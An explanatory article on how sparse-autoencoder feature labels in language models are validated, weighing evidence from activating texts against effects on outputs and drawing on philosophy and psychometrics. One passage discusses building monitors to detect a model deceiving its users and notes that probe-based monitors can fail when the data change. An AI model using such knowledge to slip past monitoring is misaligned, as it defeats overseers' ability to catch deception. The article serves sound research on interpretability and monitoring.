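# When a feature label is valid: weighing a feature's inputs against its effects on outputs

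## Features, their labels and the two kinds of evidence

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers who study language models this way divide a model's internal activity into small units called features and give each one a label, a short description in ordinary language such as "references to birdwatching" or "text in Arabic script". A model may have millions of features, too many for people to label by hand, so a second language model usually writes the labels. Researchers then use the labels to search a model for a concept, trace how it arrived at an answer, or choose which features to turn up or down to change its behaviour.

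Most labels start from the texts that activate a feature. The feature's effect on the model's output is a separate fact, and a label can fit the texts well but miss that effect.

### Tokens, layers and logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its task is to predict the next one. It begins by turning every token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, attention layers carry information from one token position to another, while MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron) process each position separately. No layer replaces the vectors it receives. It reads them, computes something and adds the result back in, so that after an attention layer and then an MLP layer the vectors $x$ have become

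$$x' = x + \sum_h h(x), \qquad x'' = x' + m(x'),$$

where each $h$ is one of the attention layer's parallel units, its heads, and $m$ is the MLP layer. This running sum is the residual stream. The picture of layers that read from it and write to it goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and later work on features takes it for granted.

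After the last layer, the model rescales the final vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called its logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, so the model is more likely to produce a token whose logit is high relative to the rest. The intermediate numbers the network computes are its activations. They change with the text, while the network's weights are fixed after training.

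### From neurons to sparse autoencoders

The neuron, a single entry in the activation vector inside an MLP layer, is the obvious unit to label because one can look up which texts make its value large. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they become active on several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that no short label fits, because it responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

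A leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network may represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, a particular combination of many neurons (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*). This can work because any one text involves only a few of the features, so features with overlapping directions seldom interfere much with each other.

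Neurons may also become polysemantic without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues show with a small calculation. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and sees four situations, A to D, each equally common and each followed by its own token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model predicts perfectly in A and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that responds to two situations over the one that responds to only one. If this argument is right, simply forcing a model's neurons to be active less often would not make them readable. Bricken and colleagues tried that approach and gave it up.

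What they did instead was to leave the model alone and train a second, smaller network on its activations. This is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. In the notation of Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do*, it consists of an encoder, which computes how active each feature is,

$$z = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}),$$

and a decoder, which uses those values to approximate the original vector:

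$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + zW_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $x$ is an activation vector from the language model, for instance the residual stream at one token. The vector $z$ has one entry per feature, typically several times as many entries as $x$, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. The decoder then rebuilds $x$ from the few features that remain. Written out, the reconstruction is $\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i$, where $d_i$, the $i$-th row of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is the decoder direction of feature $i$: the vector that the feature contributes when it is active, scaled by how active it is. A common training objective, which Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, give in their survey of 138 studies, is to minimise

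$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z)\right].$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises many or large feature activations, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

The word "feature" covers both a neuron and an entry of $z$ with its decoder direction, but researchers now usually study SAE features because they are easier to interpret. Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE with 4,096 features on a one-layer model with 512 MLP neurons, then had an annotator score features and neurons without knowing which was which. They regarded scores above 8 on their rubric as quite interpretable. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, which meant that the annotator could not even guess what it represented. The annotator was one of the paper's authors and the sample was small (162 features and neurons), but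 two automated comparisons in the same paper also found features more interpretable than neurons. Templeton, Mosconi and colleagues (2026) later trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which first appeared in 2024. Some researchers still study neurons, which provide much of the evidence on labels.

The encoder weights determine when a feature is active, and the decoder weights determine what it adds to the residual stream. Because these are separate sets of numbers, Liu and Deng treat a feature as a pair, a reading direction and a writing direction, either of which may be interpretable without the other. In some SAEs the two directions are closely aligned, as Liu and Deng found for Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. Even then, the effect of the written vector depends on what the later layers do with it. The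 training objective above has no term for that effect, so an SAE can learn to rebuild activations without its features affecting the model's output in a sensible way.

### How a feature gets its label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard way of labelling features in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They showed GPT-4 excerpts of text with a neuron's activation on each token and asked it to explain briefly what the neuron responds to. They then tested the explanation by having GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations on other text from the explanation alone. In an announcement of the same title, OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. Over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match, but the company said that the vast majority scored poorly.

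Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, rebuilt this procedure for SAEs with open models. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through the model and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they picked 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, marked the tokens on which the feature fired, and gave the excerpts to an explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B. One feature's excerpts included "were forced to retreat", "want to quickly circle back" and a sentence about the term "regression". The explainer's label described prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. A scorer model then received the label and new excerpts, and had to identify which ones activated the feature. Writing the labels cost about $200 per million features, which is why public collections of labels can now be so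 large.

The choice of excerpts affects the label. Paulo and colleagues found that an explainer given only the strongest activations tended to write concise, specific labels that didn't cover the weaker ones, while excerpts from the whole range sometimes led to labels too broad to mean much. Most current pipelines therefore mix the two. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) is typical. It uses up to ten of the strongest examples per feature and five from each quarter of the activation range, and two models each write labels and test the other's. In *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), the instructions for a model that judges features describe the span of text with the highest activation as "the primary evidence".

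Some newer methods don't label individual features. Natural language autoencoders, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) examines, use one copy of a model to describe a whole activation vector in words and another to turn the words back into a vector. But a label written from activating texts is still the default way to learn what a particular unit does.

### What goes in and what comes out

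Every step of that pipeline concerns inputs. The explainer receives texts that activate the feature, and the scorer predicts which other texts will. OpenAI acknowledged this limitation in 2023 with the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. Such a neuron might signal that the next word should begin with a capital letter, or it might add one to a running count of sentences. "Activates on full stops" would be an accurate label in either case but would not describe the neuron's role in the model.

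Input evidence is evidence about which texts activate a feature. Output evidence is about how the feature changes what the model predicts or writes. Researchers get output evidence in three main ways. Logit projection multiplies the feature's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix to score how strongly the feature directly promotes or suppresses each token. Steering means raising or lowering the feature's activation while the model runs and observing what the model writes. Ablation means setting the activation to zero or to its average value and observing what changes.

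Evidence from a feature's inputs and evidence from its effects on outputs sometimes agree. Bricken and colleagues found a feature that is active almost only on Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the model's training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The feature's logit projection favoured Arabic characters and the fragments that encode them, and ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. When they held features at a high value, the model generated text that matched their interpretations of those features. They consider a decomposition good only if the features' downstream effects are consistent with the account of when the features are active. They say they chose the features in this part of the paper because they were easy to analyse. Agreement is also easier to find in a one-layer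 model, which has no later layers to transform what a feature writes.

In larger models, the inputs that activate a feature may not match its effect on the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance but amplifies the concept of war in the output. Both facts are needed to see that the feature promotes the concept of war in social and commercial settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war".

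Either half of the evidence could mislead on its own. An explainer given only the activating texts would probably write something like "competitive business situations", and a scorer would probably do well using that label to pick out new activating texts. But anyone who amplified the feature to get more prose about business rivalry would get war instead. If the label were "war", based on the feature's effect on outputs, someone who used the feature to find passages about armed conflict would collect business news. This mismatch can arise because the model predicts the next token, so a feature can be active on the words that lead up to "war" and make "war" more likely, even if those words are about a different topic.

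Other features have a clear effect on outputs but hardly any pattern in their inputs. Paulo and colleagues describe one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple description. The research group EleutherAI reported a similar case in July 2024. The feature was active on assorted function words and punctuation marks, and the explainer model could find nothing in common among the words before them. The explainer revised its label after it was given the list of tokens that the feature promotes, which were "her", "she", "herself" and "hers". But the revised label was hard to score in the usual way, because to guess which texts activate a feature that promotes female pronouns, the scorer has to work out where the original model would have predicted one.

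These cases are hand-picked, so they don't establish how common the problem is, but they do show that "this feature represents war" can be two different claims. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) separated them early on. In the paper's observational mode, the label means that the neuron activates on all and only the texts that refer to the concept. In its intervention mode, the label means that the neuron is a causal mediator of the concept, so changing the neuron should change how the model handles the concept.

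A label may predict well which texts activate a feature but predict the feature's effects badly, or the reverse. Such a label might be false, incomplete, or useful for finding texts but not for steering. The test might also be at fault, since a feature can fail to show its effect if the experimenter changes its activation too little or in the wrong context. Which of these conclusions is right depends on what the label was meant to describe.

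## What a feature label claims

A researcher who labels a feature "deception" may be making any of at least four different claims, and evidence for one may not show whether the others are true.

| Claim | What it means for a "deception" feature | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The feature activates on all texts about deception and on no others. | It often stays inactive on texts about deception, or often activates on texts about something else. |
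| Steering | Amplifying the feature makes the model write about deception, or write deceptively. | Across a range of strengths and prompts, amplifying it yields no more such text than amplifying a random feature. |
| Use | The model relies on the feature to handle deception in normal running. | Changing the feature within its normal range makes no difference on tasks that involve deception, and no backup component explains why. |
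| Conditional | In context A the feature promotes B. In texts about negotiations, say, it promotes words for lying. | It does not promote those words when it is active in negotiations, or it is just as active in other contexts. |

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* gives the detection claim an exact form. If $S_E$ is the set of texts that fit the label $E$, and $a(q)$ is the feature's activation on a text $q$, then for every $q$ in the test set

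$$a(q) > 0 \iff q \in S_E.$$

Taken literally, a label is false if it has a single exception. Hardly any label would meet that standard, so researchers count the errors instead. A label with few errors can still mislead about the feature's effects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 2B that activates on references to political events and milestones, but whose direction promotes tokens related to days, weekends and months. "Political events" may be a good label for what activates the feature, but amplifying the feature to make the model discuss politics would probably make it discuss dates instead.

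Steering can also succeed where detection fails, as with the feature that promotes words about reputation but has no clear pattern in its inputs. Successful steering does not show that the model uses the feature when it is not being steered. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider a vector that reliably pushes a model towards refusing requests. The vector can be used to control refusal, but it may mix several concepts, or work by a route that the model does not take when it refuses without steering.

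Testing the use claim requires intervening on the model, even though the claim is about what the model does without intervention. Suppose the label is "years" and the model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is". A tester can run that prompt again but give the feature the activation it has on "The year after 2000 is". If the model relies on the feature for the year, it should now answer 2001. One failure does not refute the claim, since the model might use the feature on some other task, but each further failure makes the claim less likely. The tester also has to decide what "handling" a concept involves. Two neurons could both be labelled "numerical values" when one in the first layer detects a number and one in a middle layer compares two numbers.

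The stimuli that excite a unit may not show what the network uses it for. Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, trained a network to compute the curvature of simple surfaces from shaded images. Its units responded much like neurons in the visual cortex that researchers commonly believed were edge or bar detectors and had not associated with shading. Someone who labelled the units by the stimuli that excite them would have written "bars", although the network used them to compute curvature. Neuroscientists call the stimuli that a neuron responds to its receptive field. Lehky and Sejnowski argued that one must also look at the neuron's connections to later stages of processing, which they called its projective field.

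For the feature that links business competition with "war", a detection or steering label alone would mislead, but a conditional label works: "promotes 'war' in texts about business competition". If an experimenter amplifies the feature on neutral prompts, she removes the business context and learns only whether the feature promotes "war". To test the conditional label, she has to look at what the feature does where it is normally active.

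### Encoded and used information

The distinction between detecting a property and using it is older than sparse autoencoders. Researchers who studied earlier language models often trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of a word, such as its tense or gender, from the model's activations. They then ranked neurons by how much they helped the probe. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, objected that a successful probe shows only that the activations encode the property. The model uses that information only if changing the neurons that encode it changes the model's predictions. Showing what the model uses the information for requires a change that affects that property and leaves the rest of the word the same.

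Antverg and Belinkov compared three rankings of the 768 neurons in each layer they studied of multilingual BERT, a model that predicts words in many languages. Two rankings came from probes. The third, Probeless, sorts neurons by how far their average values differ across a grammatical property, for example between masculine and feminine words. Probeless usually came behind the other two when they tested how well a probe could read the property from the top-ranked neurons. They then shifted those neurons from the average for one value of the property towards the average for another, and counted how often the predicted word kept its dictionary form but changed the property, as when "makes" becomes "made". On this test Probeless came first in most cases and needed fewer neurons. For Spanish number in the last layer, shifting 80 neurons chosen by Probeless changed 40% of predictions in the intended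 way. Shifting 140 neurons chosen by the ranking that had done best at picking small sets for a probe changed 16%. In a second model, XLM-R, Probeless shared the lead with the other probe-based ranking.

The rankings overlapped more than chance would predict, so encoded and used information are related. But the experiment also shows that whether neurons appear to be used depends heavily on the intervention. When Antverg and Belinkov shifted 50 neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2, 49% of the model's predictions were wrong, and 37% were wrong in the intended way. When they ablated the same 50 neurons by setting them to zero, the figures were 1% and 0%. Someone who had tried only ablation would have concluded that the model did not use these neurons.

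The shift was large, though, moving the top-ranked neuron by eight times the difference between the two averages and lower-ranked neurons by smaller multiples. A shift of that size shows that the neurons can control gender, which is close to a steering claim. It is weaker evidence that the model relies on them in ordinary text.

Joshi and colleagues sort such evidence by the three rungs of computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. The lowest rung covers associations, such as a label's success in predicting activations on new text. The second covers interventions, which support statements about how a particular change affects the output, on average, over the prompts in the experiment. The top rung covers counterfactuals, which concern a single case, such as whether the model would have refused a particular request if the feature had been more active. Evidence from one rung does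 not justify a claim on a higher one. Even claims on the same rung can need different evidence. If changing a component changes the behaviour, the component is sufficient to shift the output, but it may not be necessary, because the model may have other routes to the same behaviour. A claim that the model uses a feature therefore needs more support than a claim that the feature can steer the model, even though researchers often base both on the same experiment.

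### What makes an internal state about something

Philosophers have long asked what makes a brain state about one thing, such as predators or food, rather than another. The simple answer that a state is about whatever it reliably occurs with is incomplete, because a state usually occurs with several things at once. Lecture notes from the University of Houston use the example of magnetosomes, magnetic organs that steer certain bacteria towards the oxygen-free water where they thrive. A magnetosome's orientation correlates with the Earth's magnetic field, the downward direction and the direction of oxygen-free water, so correlation alone does not determine which of these it represents. Features raise the same problem, since a feature that is active on full stops is also active wherever a new sentence is about to begin.

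Fred Dretske is the philosopher most associated with the idea that a state represents what it indicates, but he also requires the state to have played a part in producing behaviour. In Stephen Stich's summary, an internal state that indicates some condition F comes to cause a movement because it indicates F. Indicating F then becomes the state's function, and an indicator of F with that function represents F. Dretske's account therefore does not support labels based on inputs alone, because a state that indicates F but has never helped produce behaviour would not represent F. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argued that this attempt to combine correlation with function fails, although he thought parts of the failure pointed towards a better theory.

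Ruth Millikan holds that the way a signal's users respond to it determines its content. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) explains her view with the alarm calls of monkeys. The monkey that calls is the producer, and the monkeys that respond are the consumers. The call is about the circumstance in which the consumers' response would be appropriate.

In a language model, the earlier layers would be the producers and the later layers the consumers. A feature that is active on business news and leads later layers to predict "war" would then be about the word "war" coming next. The comparison is loose. In *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery*, the producer and the consumer have evolved together, so each depends on the other to do its job. A model's layers also train together, but researchers fit the sparse autoencoder afterwards. The later layers have therefore adapted to the model's activations,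 not to the features into which the autoencoder divides them. Some features may have no consumer at all, even if their inputs fit a neat pattern.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns ideas of this kind into tests. She proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property, relative to some task, if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform the task, and the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property. She offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition, and intends them to suit both accounts that stress the producer and those that stress the consumer.

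A probe is enough to test for information. Let $Z$ be the property and $h$ the activations. The information that $h$ carries about $Z$ is the uncertainty about $Z$ minus the uncertainty that remains once $h$ is known. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss $L$ is never smaller than that remaining uncertainty, so

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h) \;\geq\; H(Z) - L.$$

If a sentence is equally likely to have a singular or a plural subject, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit, so a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits proves that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about number. It is harder to test whether the system uses that information. Harding asks for an intervention that removes information about the property, leaves the activations otherwise unchanged and makes the system do worse at the task. Nobody knows how the later layers read the information, so she requires the intervention to reduce the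 information available to every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers.

To illustrate her criterion of misrepresentation, Harding imagines that BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and that a researcher blames the model for taking "waltzes" to be a verb. Suppose the researcher has labelled a feature "verbs" and finds it active on "waltzes". Under the strict detection claim, the label is wrong. But if later layers treat "waltzes" as a verb, the label may be right and the model wrong. Similarly, a "deception" feature might be active on an honest statement because the model has mistaken it for a lie. Evidence about inputs cannot distinguish a wrong label from a mistaken model, because it does not include what the model does next. Appealing to the information a feature carries does not help either, because, as *Does ChatGPT Have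 a Mind?* (2024) notes, for Dretske a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so, which leaves no room for error.

Other philosophical work on language models does not require the capacity for misrepresentation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) keeps criteria similar to information and use but finds misrepresentation redundant for identifying beliefs. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. It also objects that Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time, which makes attributions of representation less general and so less useful as explanations. This is a difficulty for labels because people read "deception" as a description of a feature wherever it occurs, while a test of use covers a particular task.

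### The argument for output evidence

Gur-Arieh and colleagues hold that the concept a feature represents depends on its causal role, meaning both how inputs activate the feature and how the feature changes outputs. Set out in steps, the case for requiring output evidence is this:

1. To label a feature is to state what it does in the model.
2. What a feature does in the model includes its effects on later computation and on the output.
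3. So a label that is false of those effects is wrong or incomplete.

The second premise is hard to deny, since a feature that changed nothing downstream would do nothing in the model. The conclusion leaves open whether a label is wrong or just incomplete, which depends on what the researcher meant by it. "Active on text about business competition" is accurate, though it omits the feature's promotion of "war". "The model's representation of business competition" is wrong if it suggests that amplifying the feature would push the model's output toward that concept. A label based only on the words a feature promotes can be just as incomplete, because responding to inputs is also part of what a feature does.

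Most of the disagreement is about the first premise. Someone who runs a monitor, for example, may not care what a feature does in the model. If the feature reliably activates on deceptive text, she can set off an alarm whenever it is active. The objection is right for monitoring. Joshi and colleagues also accept that different tasks need different evidence. Sorting texts into two classes only requires that the recovered features keep the classes separable. Steering requires that they isolate the group of directions belonging to a concept, and editing a piece of knowledge requires that they isolate individual elements.

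Even so, the monitor's designer may need more than a good score on ordinary text. Joshi and colleagues point out that probes often fail when the data change, and a feature that merely accompanies deception in the test set may not do so elsewhere. Evidence that the model uses the feature would give some reason to expect the link to hold, though no guarantee. The right feature also depends on the monitor's purpose. A feature that activates on stories about swindlers detects text about deception. Catching the model deceiving its users requires a feature that is active when the model itself deceives, and excerpts from the web cannot establish that. If there are few known cases to test on, the designer may instead assume that the feature is part of how the model deceives, which is a use claim and needs evidence from interventions.

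Another objection is that features in the middle of a model may act only on other features. For example, a feature that marks a word as the subject of its sentence need not promote any particular token, but it might help a later attention head find the subject and choose between "waves" and "wave". A test that looks for words about grammar in the model's output would find nothing, even if the label "grammatical subject" were exactly right. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. Their output-based labels come from the model's vocabulary, so they may work poorly for features that words don't easily express, such as those that track position. Labels from logit projection also predict the effects of steering less well in early layers.

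This is a good reason not to equate a feature's effects with the tokens it promotes. But the argument's second premise also covers effects on later computation, as does Lehky and Sejnowski's projective field, a neuron's connections to the next stages. A researcher could test for these effects by changing the subject feature and measuring whether later features change, or whether the verb still agrees. Such tests are harder to design, and a negative result is less informative. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as the label predicted. The labels may have been wrong, or single neurons may have been too small a unit to make a difference, so the result leaves the use claim unsupported but does not refute it.

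Finally, a researcher may offer her label only as a detection claim. The first premise is then false of her label, so the argument does not apply to it. She needs evidence that the feature activates on the right texts, but she can't be faulted for saying nothing about its effects.

The restriction can get lost. The label "deception" in a database of features looks the same whether its author meant detection or use, so a reader may take it for the stronger claim. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They attribute this to unsettled terminology and do not conclude that the findings are unreliable. A longer label such as "active on text about deception" would prevent some of the confusion, because it commits its author to much less. But a researcher who keeps to that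 wording can no longer cite the feature's activity as the reason the model lied.

So the argument holds for labels that people use to explain or change a model, but not for labels they use only to find text.

### Vague labels

A label's words can be ambiguous even when the kind of claim it makes is clear. "Deception" might or might not include a bluff at poker, a magic trick, a character in a novel who lies to himself, or an honest article about fraud. Until someone decides which cases count, neither an input test nor an output test has a definite right answer.

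Labels written by language models often name a broad category and then narrow it, so their measured accuracy can depend on how a tester reads them. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* quotes "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" from the labels that GPT-4 wrote for GPT-2's neurons. It is unclear whether this label predicts that the neuron activates on question marks. Suppose the neuron activates on every period and on no question mark, and a tester tries ten sentences of each kind. If the tester takes the label to cover only periods, the label makes no errors. If the tester takes it to cover all sentence-ending punctuation, half of the sentences that should activate the neuron do not.

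"Related to" is vaguer still, and more than 30% of the labels in that collection contain it. "Mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover all Italian food, the ingredients of a pizza, or both. Read broadly, the label fits activations that have little to do with pizza, but it also predicts activations on many foods that may leave the neuron inactive. If a tester reads it broadly when the neuron is active and narrowly when it is not, almost nothing will count against the label. Steering tests carry the same risk, because a judge has to decide whether a passage about restaurants is close enough to "pizza and related food items".

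Even a label that looks exact may need interpreting. For "years between 2000 and 2003", the researchers had to decide whether to count the end points, and chose to count them. They also removed ambiguous sentences from their test sets, which makes the remaining answers more trustworthy but means the error rates don't cover borderline cases.

One remedy is to make the explainer model write in a restricted form of English with fixed rules for words like "specifically". The same researchers observe that readers would then need training to understand the labels, which loses much of the appeal of ordinary language, and that an existing formalism such as a programming language might serve better. A short program can specify exactly which strings should activate a punctuation neuron, but it is much harder to see how anyone would write one for deception. A more modest step is to decide the borderline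 cases before running the test, by listing texts that should activate the feature, texts that should not and, for a claim about effects, outputs that would count as a failure.

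## What psychometrics means by validity

Psychologists have faced a problem much like that of feature labels for about a century. They can't observe a person's anxiety directly to check whether a questionnaire measured it, just as researchers have no answer key that lists what each feature represents. In psychometrics, the theory of psychological measurement, validity is whether a score means what people take it to mean.

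Early testers mostly judged validity by correlation. Hathcoat (2013) recounts in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment* that they counted a test as valid for anything it predicted. This is reasonable if the prediction is all that matters, as when an employer wants to know which applicants will do well in a job. It doesn't help when there is no trustworthy outcome to compare the test with.

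### A network of predictions

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, used the word "construct" for an attribute, such as anxiety, that a researcher postulates and assumes to affect test scores. In one of their examples, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. A researcher can use the scores to predict sweating without further justification. But if the researcher concludes that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it might measure academic ambition.

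If the test measures anxiety, high scorers should seem tense to people who know them, and patients with anxiety disorders should score higher than other people. If it measures ambition instead, scores should correlate with career aims and social class. In the example, the predictions about anxiety come true and the correlations with career aims and class are negligible, so ambition is an unlikely explanation.

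Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for the set of laws that tie a construct to other constructs and to observations. A construct gains support when predictions from its network succeed, especially when they concern very different kinds of behaviour. For a "deception" feature, the network might predict that the feature is more active on false testimony than on honest testimony, that amplifying it makes the model write more lies, and that ablating it makes the model worse at predicting what a liar will say next. A label that has passed only the first of these tests has very little support from the network.

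A prediction can fail because the test does not measure the construct, because the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or because the experiment was poor. Any of these could explain why amplifying a "deception" feature has no effect, and the failure alone does not show which. Cronbach and Meehl let the researcher revise her interpretation, provided that she tests the new one on fresh data. If she changes the label to "deception in legal documents" because amplifying the feature had no effect, that result is not evidence for the new label.

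They also thought that a new measure could become more trusted than the standard first used to check it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what felt hot to the touch. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch, and nobody now rejects a reading because it doesn't match how hot something feels. Likewise, researchers check labels against activating texts first because those are easy to collect, but that doesn't justify favoring them over evidence from interventions when the two conflict.

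Psychologists have not lived up to this programme. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers test their measures against a nomological network, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Interpretability researchers can take good questions from psychometrics, but psychologists have not often answered them for their own measures.

### Several concepts, several methods

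Two tests can agree because they measure the same thing or because they share a flaw. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a way to tell these apart. They observed that every test combines a trait with a method, and that both affect the score. In a 1937 study of rats that they cite, hunger and thirst correlated 0.87 when both were measured with an activity wheel, about as highly as each wheel measure correlated with itself on a second occasion (0.83 and 0.92). Hunger on the wheel correlated only 0.48 with hunger measured by an obstruction box, so the wheel scores evidently depended heavily on the method.

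Campbell and Fiske defined reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between attempts by methods that are as different as possible. To examine both, a researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and puts all the correlations in one matrix. They gave four rules for reading it:

1. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly above zero, and strongly enough to be worth pursuing. This is convergent validity.
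2. Each of these correlations should be higher than those between measures that share neither trait nor method.
3. Each should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits should show the same pattern of relationships with each other whichever methods the researcher uses.

The last three rules concern discriminant validity, which means that a measure separates its target from other things.

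To apply this to labels, let features take the place of people. Suppose a researcher picks 200 features and gives each one six scores. Three come from an input test, which measures how well the feature's activation picks out texts about deception, law and weather. The other three come from an output test, which measures how much more the model writes about each of those topics when she amplifies the feature. She then correlates the six scores across the 200 features. The numbers in the next two tables are invented. Reliabilities are in brackets, and correlations between the two tests of the same concept are in bold.

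In the first table, the tests support the labels:

| | Deception, input | Law, input | Weather, input | Deception, output | Law, output | Weather, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, input | (0.90) | | | | | |
| Law, input | 0.30 | (0.88) | | | | |
| Weather, input | 0.10 | 0.12 | (0.91) | | | |
| Deception, output | **0.60** | 0.18 | 0.06 | (0.70) | | |
| Law, output | 0.20 | **0.58** | 0.09 | 0.28 | (0.72) | |
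| Weather, output | 0.05 | 0.08 | **0.65** | 0.09 | 0.12 | (0.75) |

All four rules hold here. Features that respond to texts about deception also tend to make the model write about deception, and the same is true for law and weather. The bold values are higher than all the others outside the brackets. Deception and law are somewhat related under both tests, as expected, since both come up in fraud trials. Weather is not closely related to either.

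In the second table, the scores mostly reflect the method:

| | Deception, input | Law, input | Weather, input | Deception, output | Law, output | Weather, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, input | (0.90) | | | | | |
| Law, input | 0.70 | (0.88) | | | | |
| Weather, input | 0.66 | 0.68 | (0.91) | | | |
| Deception, output | **0.12** | 0.13 | 0.11 | (0.70) | | |
| Law, output | 0.11 | **0.10** | 0.12 | 0.62 | (0.72) | |
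| Weather, output | 0.13 | 0.10 | **0.12** | 0.60 | 0.61 | (0.75) |

Here a feature that scores high for deception on the input test also scores high for law and weather. This could happen if a lenient judge finds a trace of any topic in some features' texts. On the output test, some features may disturb the model's writing so much that a judge sees every topic in it. The reliabilities are the same as before, so a researcher who ran only one test on one concept would have seen no sign of the problem.

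A subtler problem arises if the two methods are not independent, for example because the same language model judges both the activating texts and the steered outputs. That model's biases would then raise all the correlations between the tests, including the bold ones. A correlation of 0.45 for deception is little evidence of validity if deception on one test also correlates 0.43 with weather on the other. Campbell and Fiske found a similar pattern in a study of intelligence and effort. Peer ratings and objective measures correlated 0.46 for intelligence and 0.40 for effort, but rated intelligence also correlated 0.46 with measured effort.

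A high value in the wrong place can still be informative. If many features resembled the one that is active on business competition and promotes "war", scores for business on the input test would correlate with scores for war on the output test. Campbell and Fiske accepted that such a correlation might be evidence of validity if a proper theory predicted it, and a conditional label is a small theory of this kind.

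The researcher needs features that vary in how closely they relate to each concept. Most features have nothing to do with weather, so in a random sample nearly all the weather scores would be close to zero and their correlations wouldn't be very informative. She also needs concepts that people might confuse, such as deception, sarcasm and fiction, because separating deception from weather is easy. Even then, she would have shown only that her measure differs from the concepts she included.

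Campbell and Fiske list three possible explanations for two tests of a concept not agreeing at all: neither method is adequate, one of them measures something else, or the trait is not a single thing. The third is especially relevant here because a feature's inputs and its effects may be two separate properties.

### How noise hides agreement

Two tests can also seem to disagree because they are noisy. Suppose that each score is the sum of a true value and a random error, and that the errors are unrelated to the true values and to each other. Reliability is then the share of the variation in the scores that comes from the true values. Random errors spread the scores out but add nothing to how the two sets of scores vary together, so they shrink the correlation:

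$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

Unreliable tests lower the observed correlation between two measures, an effect psychometricians call attenuation. If the true correlation is 0.8 and the tests have reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, the observed correlation is $0.8 \times \sqrt{0.4 \times 0.5} \approx 0.36$. Someone who saw only 0.36 might conclude that a feature's inputs and effects have little to do with each other. With tests this noisy, even a perfect true correlation would show up as only about 0.45.

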